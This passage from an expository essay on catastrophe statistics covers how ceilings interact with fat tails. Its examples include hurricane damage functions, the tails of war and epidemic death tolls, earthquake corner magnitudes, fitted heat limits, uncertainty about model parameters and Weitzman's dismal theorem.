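All three outputs have the same ceiling and count as thin-tailed, but damage of at least 99% of the maximum is 85 times more likely under the power law than under the Gaussian-like input. Among events that cause at least half the maximum damage, 47% reach at least 99% of the maximum under the power law, 12% under the exponential and 0.55% under the Gaussian-like input. The ceiling has moved the probability of outcomes above 100% to just below 100%.

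Averages differ much less. Events past the midpoint cause about 90% of the maximum damage on average under the power law, 79% under the exponential and 70% under the Gaussian-like input. An insurer that covers many such cities could tolerate assuming the wrong tail, since its estimate of the average loss from these events would be off by less than a third, but the inhabitants of one city could not, because they want to know whether it will survive.

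The pile-up also shows in the shape parameter ξ of extreme value theory. Near the ceiling, each tenfold cut in the undamaged share requires only 2.3 more units of input. With a Gaussian-like input, the probability still falls fast enough that the output has ξ = 0 despite its upper limit. With the exponential input, ξ is about −2.2. With the power law, so much probability collects at the ceiling that no member of the generalized extreme value family describes the largest outputs. Fitting a tail to the causes and then applying the response would work better than fitting that family to damage records.

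The effect of the input's tail also depends on how steep the response is. If the slope is 10 instead of 1, an input of 10.46 produces 99% of the maximum, and the three probabilities are 0.91%, 0.81% and 0.65%. They are close because the example fixes the chance of exceeding 10 in advance. In practice that chance may be unknown. If a dam has never faced a flood near its breaking point, the probability that it breaks is the probability of such a flood, and knowing the shape of the response doesn't help estimate it.

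Buildings, bridges and bank balance sheets withstand stress up to some level and then fail. Taleb and West call such systems particularly fragile to errors in the assumed distribution of the stress, because extra uncertainty raises the chance of passing the breaking point. The label "benign" fits these systems poorly unless it refers only to the statistics of the output.

Making the cause of a bounded harm more variable can also increase the average harm. With the same logistic curve, a steady input of 8 causes 12% of the maximum damage. An input that alternates between 6 and 10 has the same average, but it causes damage of 1.8% and 50%, which averages 26%. Above the midpoint, where the curve is concave, the effect reverses. A steady 12 causes 88%, while alternating between 10 and 14 causes an average of 74%. Most infrastructure normally operates well below its midpoint, where a more variable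 input increases average damage.

### Hurricane wind damage

Insurers face both a convex response and a saturating one when they estimate hurricane losses. Nordhaus (2006), in *The Economics of Hurricanes in the United States*, found that total damage rises with about the eighth power of maximum wind speed, so a storm with 10% stronger winds causes about 2.1 times the damage. The rule must fail at high enough speeds, because a building cannot lose more than its whole value.

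Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, therefore used a function with a ceiling. The fraction of a property's value that the wind destroys is

f = v³/(1 + v³), where v = max(V − V₀, 0)/(V½ − V₀)

V is the wind speed, V₀ is the speed below which there is no damage, and V½ is the speed that destroys half the value. Emanuel set V₀ at 50 knots because builders design most structures to withstand the winds they often meet. He expected damage to grow as the cube of the wind speed above that threshold, and he tried two values of V½ to see how sensitive the results were.

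| Wind speed (knots) | Value lost if V½ = 150 | Value lost if V½ = 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 11% | 37% |
| 150 | 50% | 82% |
| 200 | 77% | 94% |

This function can look like Nordhaus's rule over part of its range. With V½ = 150, damage rises as about the eighth power of wind speed at 80 knots, but only as the 2.25 power at 150 knots. Someone with data only for moderate winds could easily mistake the curve for a pure power law and predict losses many times the value of the property.

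In this case, little probability accumulates near the 100% ceiling, because the cubic function approaches it much more slowly than a logistic curve does. Destroying 99% of the value would take winds of about 330 knots with the lower V½ and 510 with the higher, both faster than in any hurricane on record. Emanuel calls the function highly idealized. It leaves out gusts, wind direction, storm duration and all flooding.

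Total losses from a hurricane appear to be fat-tailed, even though the damage to any one building is bounded. *Statistics of Hurricane Damage in the US* (Willoughby and Hernandez, 2014) notes that thermodynamics limits a hurricane's intensity and that its size is limited too. But after adjustment for population, wealth and inflation, losses from the 33 most destructive storms to hit the US since 1900 fit a power law with α = 1.14.

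Conte and Kelly (2016), in *An Imperfect Storm*, also rejected a thin tail for total losses. Their estimates imply that total losses have a finite mean and an infinite variance. They traced the fat tail to the number of properties in a storm's path, and found that neither storm strength nor the variation in damage between properties could produce it.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each storm hits one town at random and destroys a fraction f of its value W, and that f does not depend on W. If the values of towns follow P(W > w) = w^(−α), with the smallest town worth 1, then for a loss x of at least 1

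P(fW > x) = E[f^α] · x^(−α)

where E[f^α] is the average of f^α over storms. The damage function affects only the constant in front, and the tail index of the losses is the tail index of the towns. If stronger buildings halved f in every storm, large losses would become less likely by a factor of 2^α, but a loss twice as large would still be rarer by the same factor as before. Conte and Kelly reach the same conclusion about policy. In their model, cutting emissions, adapting buildings and reducing subsidies for coastal development can make the tail less thick without changing its shape parameter.

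The sizes of towns do have a fat tail. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest town is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third, and so on, which corresponds to α = 1. Willoughby and Hernandez tested whether this could account for the losses. They drew random groups of towns from an artificial list of 400 that follows Zipf's law, multiplied each town's value by a random fraction, and summed the results. Groups of four to eight towns gave tail indices between 1.1 and 1.4, close to those of the real losses, although the index varied a lot between runs.

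The match with real places is less close. Willoughby and Hernandez estimated a tail index of 1.145 for the populations of American coastal counties in 1900 and 1.852 in 2010. They attribute the change to counties that once held a single dominant town and now hold several. The adjusted losses describe what past storms would do to the coast with its recent population, so 1.852 seems the more relevant figure. It is well above 1.14. County boundaries may explain part of the gap, since they can split a large city.

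*Understanding Damage from Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* (Hernandez and Willoughby, 2018) reports another mismatch. Its simplified model of a coast reproduces the tail of the losses, which contains about 10% of damaging storms and two-thirds of the damage. But losses across all storms are roughly lognormal and vary more than the model can explain. If the whole distribution is lognormal, the power law may be just an approximation to its upper part. The earlier paper warns that extreme losses extrapolated from the power law may be artefacts.

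Emanuel and Dixon (2026), in *Volatility in Tropical Cyclone Losses*, simulated a large number of storms with a physical model and applied a damage function to property across the eastern United States. The resulting losses, which they call "slim-tailed", had a nearly exponential tail. The weather and the uneven distribution of property both contributed substantially to the volatility of losses, but together they did not produce a fat tail.

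Part of the disagreement may come from what each estimate covers. Emanuel and Dixon simulated wind losses, while the historical totals include flood damage, which was severe in Katrina. The simulations also include many more extreme storms than a century of records can. If the property values of 400 towns follow Zipf's law, the largest town has 15% of the total value, so no storm can cause a loss more than 6.6 times the value of that town. Losses could follow a power law up to roughly the value of the largest city and then become rare much faster. Historical records would mostly cover the power-law range, while a long simulation would also show the faster decline beyond it. But a simulated tail depends on its damage function and property data, and Emanuel's earlier work shows how uncertain the damage function is.

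The difference matters to an insurer. Willoughby and Hernandez found α = 1.37 for total losses per season. If losses exceed some level in 10% of years, they exceed three times that level in 2.2% of years under this power law, and in 0.1% under an exponential that starts from zero.

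## Ceilings far beyond the data: wars, epidemics, earthquakes and heat

No war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive, and no earthquake can release more energy than the rock around its fault has stored. Every real catastrophe has a ceiling, so strictly speaking it is thin-tailed. Fat tails can still matter in practice, because whether a ceiling makes a thin-tailed forecast right depends on how far it lies beyond the events of interest.

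### A power law with a ceiling

Suppose that the deaths in a disaster follow a power law with α = 0.5 between L = 10,000 and H = 8 billion, and that nothing larger can happen. Removing everything above H and rescaling the rest gives

P(X > x) = [√(L/x) − √(L/H)] / [1 − √(L/H)]

To find the mean, multiply the density by x and integrate from L to H:

mean = √L·(√H − √L) / (1 − √(L/H)) = √(LH)

This is exact and comes to about 8.9 million deaths. The ceiling sets the mean's value as well as making it finite, so if H falls to 80 million, the mean falls tenfold, to about 890,000.

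Records could hardly show which ceiling is right. Under the higher one, only 1% of disasters kill more than 80 million people, but they account for 90% of the mean death toll. A list of 50 disasters has a 60% chance of including none that large.

How much the ceiling matters to the mean depends on the tail index:

| Tail index α | Mean if H = 8 billion | Mean if H = 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 million | 890,000 |
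| 1 | 136,000 | 90,000 |
| 1.5 | 29,970 | 29,660 |

Probabilities are much less sensitive to the ceiling. As long as L is tiny compared with x, the ceiling lowers the chance of exceeding x by a fraction of about (x/H)^α. With α = 0.5, a ceiling of 8 billion lowers the chance of more than 80 million deaths by only 10%. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) treats the number of victims of a catastrophe as if it had no upper limit. This has little effect on the chance of exceeding a death toll far below the ceiling, but it makes the mean infinite if α is below 1.

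A forecaster who reasoned that a bounded variable is thin-tailed and so used an exponential would do much worse. With the same starting point and the same mean of 8.9 million deaths, an exponential gives a 1 in 72,000 chance that a disaster kills more than 100 million people, while the bounded power law gives 1 in 110. For more than a billion deaths, the exponential gives about 10⁻⁴⁹ and the bounded power law gives 1 in 490.

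### The dual distribution

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, proposed a way to estimate the mean of a quantity like this. Extreme value theory would assign a bounded variable to the type with an upper limit, but a fit to data far below that limit gives a fat tail and often an infinite mean. Their method removes the ceiling, fits the tail, and then puts the ceiling back:

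1. Stretch each observation Y, which lies between L and H, into a "dual" value with no upper limit: Z = L − H·ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the dual values above a threshold.
3. Convert the fitted distribution back to the original scale, where it ends at H, and calculate its mean. They call this the shadow mean, because it includes events that the data do not contain.

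The stretching reverses the kind of saturation that piles probability up at a ceiling. It leaves small events almost unchanged and sends the ceiling to infinity. With H = 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015, it works out as follows:

| Share of the population killed | Deaths | Dual value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 72.4 million |
| 19% | 1.37 billion | 1.52 billion |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
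| 90% | 6.5 billion | 16.6 billion |
| 99% | 7.1 billion | 33.2 billion |

Cirillo and Taleb applied this to 565 armed conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, scaling each toll up to today's population. The deadliest by that measure was the war of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China, which killed an estimated 19% of the people then alive. For conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths, they found ξ = 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13, so α is about 0.63. The recorded conflicts above that threshold average 17.7 million deaths, and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. Putting the published parameters into their formula gives about 30 million, still well above the recorded average. Raising the ceiling H to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, since the mean grows as H^(1 − α), or roughly H^0.37.

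The data are rough. The dataset records 13 million deaths from the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, but Cirillo and Taleb say the true toll could conceivably be ten times smaller. When they reran the fit on resampled conflicts, ξ fell to 1 or below less than 0.5% of the time, so the finding of a very fat tail does not depend on any one historical account.

The shadow mean itself is less secure, because under the fitted distribution about 60% of it comes from wars that would kill more than 19% of humanity, and no war has ever done that. The method assumes that the power law still holds for such wars and bends only as the death toll approaches the whole population. If something kept wars from killing more than a tenth of the population, the shadow mean would fall by more than half. The Three Kingdoms death toll, if correct, is evidence against a limit that low.

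### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. This time their main results used actual death tolls. Above 200,000 deaths, they found ξ = 1.62 (so α is again about 0.62) and a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

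The 20.1 million figure seems to result from an error. It uses a scale parameter that describes the tail of all 72 epidemics, but the mean should cover only the 25 largest. With the scale fitted to those 25, the same formula gives about 57 million, four times the recorded average. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, the largest in the data at 137.5 million deaths. The standard error of ξ is also large, at 0.52. With the scale held fixed, lowering ξ by one standard error gives a shadow mean of 14 million, and raising it by one gives 147 million. Even with a ceiling of 7.7 billion, which makes the mean finite, 25 epidemics are too few to estimate it well.

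Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and questioned whether the tail is fat. The dual transformation hardly affects the fit, since it changes even the Black Death's death toll by only about 1%. A power law with α = 0.34 passes a goodness-of-fit test above 33,000 deaths, but a lognormal fits the whole list from 1,000 deaths up. The fitted α also rises with the threshold, to 0.45 above 360,000 deaths and to more than 1 at the highest thresholds, whereas it would stay steady under a true power law. Data simulated from the lognormal show the same rise.

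Corral adds that the Hill estimator cannot show whether ξ is positive, because it assumes that it is. A likelihood test favors the power law for the 21 largest epidemics, but in the lognormal simulations it also favored the power law for the 23 largest values on average.

The lognormal also needs a ceiling. For epidemics that pass a million deaths, the fitted lognormal has a mean of 109 million, compared with a recorded average of 21 million. More than half of the 109 million comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capping every epidemic at the world population roughly halves the mean but still leaves it far above the recorded average. Corral warns against choosing the form of such a cut-off for convenience, because the result depends on the form as well as on H.

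Both analyses rely on the same weak record of epidemics. The list contains only one epidemic, the Black Death, between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485. Corral names ten Spanish epidemics that are missing from the list, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Resampling the list, as Cirillo and Taleb do, cannot correct for events that were never on it. However, leaving out everything before 1485, including the Black Death, hardly changes the fit (α = 0.33).

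Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled a larger record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics. They studied intensity, which is deaths divided by world population and by duration in years, rather than total deaths, partly because intensity has no upper limit. An epidemic that killed everyone in six months would have an intensity of 200% a year. From the 182 epidemics with known tolls and durations, they estimated ξ = 1.40, or α = 0.71.

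The change of variable avoids a cut-off in the fit, but the ceiling remains, because intensity multiplied by duration is still the share of people killed and cannot exceed one. This affects the most dramatic extrapolation, which Marani and colleagues made in a conference abstract from the same year. They put the return period of a pandemic that kills most of humanity at less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. The 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic on their record, killed 5.7 people per 1,000 per year. Reaching 500 per 1,000 means extending the power law by a factor of almost 90, into a range where the ceiling on deaths begins to matter and the record contains no epidemics.

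For epidemics closer in intensity to those on record, the results of Marani and colleagues depend more on how often epidemics start. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had a return period of 91 years around the time it struck, but 400 years (95% interval 332 to 489) at the rate of new epidemics between 2000 and 2019. If diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider plausible in coming decades, the return period would drop to 127 years. The 95% interval accounts for errors in the historical death tolls, but not for possible changes in the distribution of intensity since 1600, such as those due to antibiotics and vaccines.

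There is also a theoretical reason to expect a fat tail. When an epidemic gets large, people act to contain it, which pushes the number of new infections per case down towards the critical value of 1, where α = 0.5. Corral considers this argument reasonable but highly idealised.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

Besides the shape of the tail, the chance of a huge war depends on how often wars break out and whether the pattern of the past still holds. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The sizes of wars above 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with a tail index of 0.53. New wars began at random, on average every 1.91 years.

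Clauset estimates a 43% chance over a century of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million), if nothing has changed. This estimate depends little on the tail, because one such war in 181 years of records implies a 42% chance by simple counting. The tail matters for larger wars, where the pure power law gives absurd results. Extended from the Second World War, it predicts a war with more than eight billion battle deaths about once in 5,000 years.

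The relative quiet since 1945 could be luck, though many scholars think the pattern of war changed then and call the decades since the "long peace". A war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes and found a stretch at least this quiet in 62% of them. The quiet would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar view from their longer record, in which conflicts with more than five million deaths are 93 years apart on average.

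These results do not show that the risk is constant, because the test has little power. It would need another hundred years of peace to detect a halving in the rate of large wars, even though such a halving would lower the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War from 42% to 24% per century.

More recent work suggests that the distribution of battle deaths has changed. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) identifies a point in the record of the same 95 wars after which the distribution's parameters differ. But that analysis leaves out the wars before 1914, so the comparison begins with the First World War. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds a division of the record that supports the long peace, using an algorithm that assumes from the start that the two world wars are likely turning points. Both choices are defensible, but they make it easier to find a decline after 1945.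 A real decline seems plausible, but its size remains uncertain.

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism that limits wars. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared battle deaths in each year of a conflict with those in the year before, using data for 1946 to 2008. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. But civil wars that had become very large tended to subside, which would thin the tail at death tolls far below any ceiling set by population. They conclude that wars between states carry a persistent risk of escalating, though this is based on less data, only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars.

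### Earthquakes and the corner magnitude

Earthquakes have better records than wars, and physics says more about their limits. The Gutenberg–Richter law describes how the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M falls as M rises:

log₁₀ N = a − b·M

The constant a reflects how active a region is, and b is close to 1 almost everywhere, so each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. The energy E follows log₁₀ E = 1.5·M + constant, so each unit of magnitude multiplies it by 10^1.5, or about 32. Substituting for M gives

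N ∝ E^(−b/1.5) = E^(−2/3)

The tail index for energy is therefore about 2/3, and the mean is infinite. Earthquakes one unit larger are ten times rarer but release 32 times the energy, so together they release about 3.2 times as much as the earthquakes one unit smaller. If the law held at all magnitudes, the total would grow without limit. The slow movement of tectonic plates supplies only a finite amount of energy, so above some magnitude earthquakes must be rarer than the law predicts.

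Seismologists often describe the bend with a tapered power law. They usually apply it to seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area of the fault that slips times the distance it slips, and which grows with magnitude at the same rate as energy. Above a threshold t, the tapered law is

P(X > x) = (t/x)^(2/3) · e^(−(x − t)/x_c)

The exponential factor dominates above the corner moment x_c, and the corresponding magnitude is called the corner magnitude. Larger earthquakes are possible, but the taper lowers their probability by a factor of about 280 at half a magnitude unit above the corner and by a factor of more than 10¹³ at a full unit above.

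The corner is hard to estimate from earthquake records because few earthquakes come near it, but it can also be estimated from plate motion. Satellite measurements show how fast two plates converge, which limits the average moment that earthquakes can release per year. Under the tapered law, this average grows as the cube root of the corner moment x_c, so one can solve for x_c, but doing so magnifies errors. If earthquakes release twice as much of the plate motion as assumed, the corner moment must be eight times larger, which raises the corner magnitude by 0.6.

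Before 2011, Japanese official assessments divided the plate boundary off north-eastern Honshu into segments and assumed a maximum of about magnitude 8.2. On 11 March 2011 several segments broke together in the Tohoku earthquake, which had a magnitude of 9.0 to 9.1 and released roughly 20 times the energy of the assumed maximum. The assumed maximum implied zero probability for earthquakes of at least 9.0, but under a Gutenberg–Richter law with b = 1 and no taper at large magnitudes, they are only about six times rarer than those of at least 8.2.

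The records behind the assumption covered a few centuries, too short a time to show that the segments never break together, so the absence of larger earthquakes from them gave a false ceiling. McCaffrey had already argued in *Global frequency of magnitude 9 earthquakes* (2008) that the historical record was too short to rule out a magnitude 9 at any subduction zone, where one plate slides beneath another. After the disaster, Kagan and Jackson used plate motion in *Tohoku Earthquake: A Surprise?* (2013) to estimate a usable ceiling, with maximum magnitudes of 9.0 to 9.7 for subduction zones generally.

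### Fitted limits on heat

A statistical fit can also produce a false ceiling that nobody assumed. Fits to hot-day temperatures usually give a negative ξ, which implies an upper limit. For yearly maxima, that limit is μ + σ/|ξ|. If the yearly maximum temperatures at some location have μ = 32°C, σ = 2°C and ξ = −0.25, the limit is 40°C.

With 70 years of data, the standard error of ξ is roughly 0.07. Changing ξ by two standard errors in either direction, with μ and σ held fixed, puts the limit anywhere from 37 to 50°C. At the upper end of that range, about one year in 195 has a day above 40°C. Treating the best estimate as a physical limit ignores this uncertainty, and the same is true of the fitted limit on geomagnetic storms.

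At the end of June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America broke records by several degrees. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, breaking the previous Canadian record of 45.0°C. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast of the US and Canada in June 2021*, Philip and colleagues (2022) fitted the generalized extreme value distribution to the hottest day of each year across the region, and let it shift with global warming. When they used only the years before 2021, the 2021 value was above the fitted upper limit, so the event was impossible under the fitted distribution, even in the warmer climate of 2021.

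Once they included 2021 in the fit, the limit rose and the estimated return period was around 1,000 years. This estimate is rough because the fit included the very event whose probability was being estimated. Philip and colleagues leave open two explanations. The heatwave may have been extremely bad luck in a climate that warming had already made hotter. Or warming may have changed the weather in ways that the shifted distribution does not capture, for instance through dry soils, in which case the fitted distribution does not apply.

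Physics can supply a better limit than a fitted ξ, one that does not depend on how hot the past 70 summers happened to be. In *An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land*, Zhang and Boos (2023) derive such a limit from the fact that air near the ground rises once it becomes hot and moist enough compared with the air several kilometres up. The rising air brings clouds and rain, which stop the heating. The limit depends on the temperature aloft and on how dry the surface air is, so it changes from day to day and rises as the climate warms.

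### Ceilings within reach

Economic losses sometimes lie much closer to their ceiling. In *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, Veetil and Vemmarath (2026) modelled the closure of twelve narrow shipping passages, using trade in materials and components among 87 economies. A sustained closure of the Strait of Hormuz would remove about 2.8% of world GDP if no oil bypassed the strait, and at least half that if pipelines carried some of it. Losses are heavy-tailed across countries. The Gulf exporters would lose more than a tenth of their GDP and South Korea about a tenth. Most of the world would lose less than 1% with the pipelines in use.

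If production cannot fall below zero, a country cannot lose more than 100% of it, so a power law for these shares can hold only over a narrow range. Suppose that losses above 1% of GDP followed a power law with α = 1. Of the countries with such losses, one in ten would lose more than 10% of GDP, and one in a hundred would lose more than it produces. Cutting the distribution off at 100% lowers the chance of losing more than 10% only slightly, from 10% to 9.1%, but it halves the chance of losing more than 50%. The distribution begins to bend away from the power law at losses only a few times larger than those the model already gives for the worst-hit countries.

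Veetil and Vemmarath find that closing a strait can cause more damage than the value of the goods that pass through it, because a refinery without crude oil also fails to supply the factories that depend on it. The damage is limited when several passages close together, because a ship stopped at Bab-el-Mandeb, at the southern end of the Red Sea, cannot be stopped again at Suez. Closing Hormuz, Bab-el-Mandeb and Suez together therefore costs about a tenth less than the sum of the three separate closures.

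The fraction (x/H)^α is a quick check of whether a known ceiling matters to a probability. The table applies it to a power law that stops abruptly at H. The ceiling for earthquakes and the tail index for GDP losses are illustrative assumptions.

| Event | Ceiling | α | How much the ceiling lowers the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with 16.6 million battle deaths | 8 billion | 0.53 | 4% |
| Epidemic with 100 million deaths | 8 billion | 0.62 | 7% |
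| Epidemic with 2 billion deaths | 8 billion | 0.62 | 42% |
| Earthquake of magnitude 9.0 | magnitude 9.5 | 0.67 | 32% |
| Country losing half its GDP | 100% | 1 | 50% |

A ceiling should change a forecast when physics or accounting establishes it and it is no more than a few times the size of the event being forecast. World population is certainly a ceiling on deaths, but it is too far above the toll of any past war or epidemic to make another of that size much less likely. To justify a thinner tail at 100 million deaths, a forecaster would need evidence that something stops wars or epidemics well before they kill everyone.

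## How uncertainty about the model makes a tail fatter

A forecast can have a fatter tail than the process behind it. If losses follow a bell curve but nobody knows its standard deviation, a forecaster has to average the curves for all the plausible values. Far above the mean, nearly all the probability comes from the curves with the largest standard deviations, so the average falls more slowly than a bell curve with a known standard deviation would.

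### Ten observations from a bell curve

Suppose that n independent observations come from a Gaussian with an unknown mean and standard deviation. Call their average x̄ and their sample standard deviation s. For the next observation X, the quantity

(X − x̄) / (s·√(1 + 1/n))

follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of n − 1. The forecast is therefore fat-tailed, although the data come from a thin-tailed process.

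With n = 10, a value five sample standard deviations above x̄ has a t statistic of 5/√1.1 = 4.77, and the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 2,000. If the mean and standard deviation were known, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million. Anyone can check the 1 in 2,000 figure by repeatedly drawing eleven values from a bell curve and counting how often the eleventh exceeds the average of the first ten by more than 5s, where s is the sample standard deviation of those ten. When it does, the eleventh value is typically less than three true standard deviations above the average, and s is only a little over half the true standard deviation because the first ten values happened to lie close together.

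| Observations | Chance of exceeding x̄ + 5s | Chance of exceeding x̄ + 10s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 380,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 21 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Mean and standard deviation known | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 10²³ |

This tail thins quickly as data accumulate. Thirty observations give a tail index of 29, whereas the fitted index for wars is below 1, so an unknown standard deviation cannot by itself explain a tail that fat. But uncertainty about the standard deviation matters a great deal when records are short or the event is very remote. Even with 100 observations, exceeding 10s is about nine million times as likely as it would be with known parameters.

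*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) extends the result to other distributions with an unknown scale. Before seeing the data, the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible scale. If these probabilities, called the prior, fall only as a power of the scale, the forecast has a power-law tail. If physics sets a firm upper limit on the standard deviation of a bell curve, the forecast is thin-tailed again, because the average includes no curve wider than that limit.

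### Errors in the estimate of errors

Taleb (2011), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, starts from an expert's guess, instead of data, that the standard deviation is σ. The guess may be off by a fraction a in either direction, so the forecast is the average of two bell curves, with standard deviations σ(1 + a) and σ(1 − a).

With σ = 1.5 and a = 0.2, the chance of exceeding 6 is 0.003% if the guess for σ is exactly right. It is 0.043% if the true value is 1.8 and almost zero if it is 1.2, so the average is about 0.021%, seven times the original figure. Uncertainty about σ raises the chance of exceeding any level more than about 1.4σ above the mean and slightly lowers it for levels between the mean and that point.

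The error rate a is also an estimate, with its own error, and so on. Taleb models this by multiplying σ by 1 + a or 1 − a once for every layer of error. With a = 0.1, the chances of extreme values grow by these factors:

| Layers of error | Beyond 3σ | Beyond 5σ | Beyond 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 146 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 4.4 | 805 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 25 | 8.6 | 5,300 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

Each layer also multiplies the variance by 1 + a². If a is the same in every layer, the variance grows without limit as layers are added, however small a is. Taleb concludes that forecasters should use power laws, or at least distributions with infinite variance, whatever the past data look like.

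This conclusion depends on both conditions. If a starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth with each layer, the variance never grows by more than about 23% (Taleb gives 28%). With any finite number of layers, the forecast remains thin-tailed, because its widest bell curve has a standard deviation of σ(1 + a)^N after N layers. With a = 1%, the variance takes about 6,900 layers to double, and it is hard to say what an error at the 6,900th layer would represent. Taleb accepts that a forecaster may stop somewhere, provided the forecaster openly states the stopping point as an assumption. The argument gives a strong reason to raise estimates of very small probabilities, but a much weaker reason to assume infinite variance.

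### Feedbacks in the climate

Uncertainty about a model's parameters can also fatten a tail through the model's own response. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is the standard example. According to Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, it would be about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds and ice change too. If these feedbacks add a fraction f of the total warming ΔT to the initial warming ΔT₀, then ΔT = ΔT₀ + f·ΔT, so

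ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

Roe and Baker use a bell curve for f, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of the climate models of the time. Equal steps in f give very unequal steps in warming:

| Feedback f | Distance from the mean | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | −2 standard deviations | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 | −1 | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | 0 | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | +1 | 5.5°C |
| 0.91 | +2 | 13.3°C |

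For warming to exceed x, f must exceed 1 − ΔT₀/x. When x is very large, the range of values between that threshold and 1 has a width of only ΔT₀/x, so the probability falls as 1/x. A Gaussian f therefore gives warming a power-law tail with an index of 1 and an infinite mean. However, the power law appears only at tens of degrees of warming, where a constant f no longer plausibly describes the climate. The Gaussian also gives a 0.4% chance that f is 1 or more, which would mean runaway warming, and Roe and Baker call such values unphysical. The long upper tail at 5 or 10°C is therefore more credible than its exact form at 50°C.

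Roe and Baker argue that better climate science would narrow the range of sensitivity only slightly. For standard deviations of f between 0.10 and 0.20, the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C stays at 18–20%. But the chance of more than 8°C falls from 16% to 2% as the standard deviation drops from 0.20 to 0.10. Better knowledge of the feedbacks can therefore thin the part of the tail that matters most for catastrophes.

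The range has narrowed. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range for sensitivity of 2 to 4.5°C and could not exclude much higher values. Its latest full assessment, from 2021, gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. If 2 and 5°C are the 5% and 95% points, the feedback formula implies a mean f of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The chance of more than 10°C is then about 0.3%, down from 3.8% with the values of Roe and Baker. This is only an illustration, since the IPCC's range does not specify the shape of the tail above 5°C.

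Sensitivity in this sense leaves out some slow feedbacks, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. Weitzman cites an estimate that these add 0.067 to f. This would raise a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but it would raise 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. On this basis, he assumes a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases eventually causes more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance that it causes more than 20°C. He calls these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

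### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's main result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns how much people should pay to insure against such outcomes. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of consumption today. The theorem combines three premises:

1. The forecast of ln C has a fat lower tail, because nobody knows the scale of the uncertainty and past data can reveal little about extremes.
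2. As C approaches zero, utility falls without limit, and the value of one more unit of consumption rises without limit. In the usual formula this value is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk and is often about 2.
3. Nothing known in advance keeps C above some positive level.

The price people should pay today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is proportional to the average of C^(−η). Under these premises that average is infinite, so the guarantee would be worth any price.

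To see why, we can write C = e^(−y), so that a larger y means a deeper collapse. The value of an extra unit is e^(ηy), which for η = 2 grows 7.4-fold each time y rises by 1. If y has a power-law tail with an index of 9, as it would after ten observations, its density falls as y^(−10), a drop of only 39% between y = 20 and y = 21. The product of value and density therefore keeps rising for all y above 5.

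At y = 5, however, consumption is 0.7% of today's level, and hardly anyone could survive on that. The infinity comes entirely from worlds where people have even less, so much of the dispute is about how to value those worlds.

To keep the numbers finite, Weitzman put a floor under consumption and linked that floor to the value of avoiding the end of civilisation. Strictly, the theorem is that the price of the guarantee grows without limit as this value grows and the floor approaches zero. Weitzman did not propose spending everything on climate policy.

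### Objections to the premises

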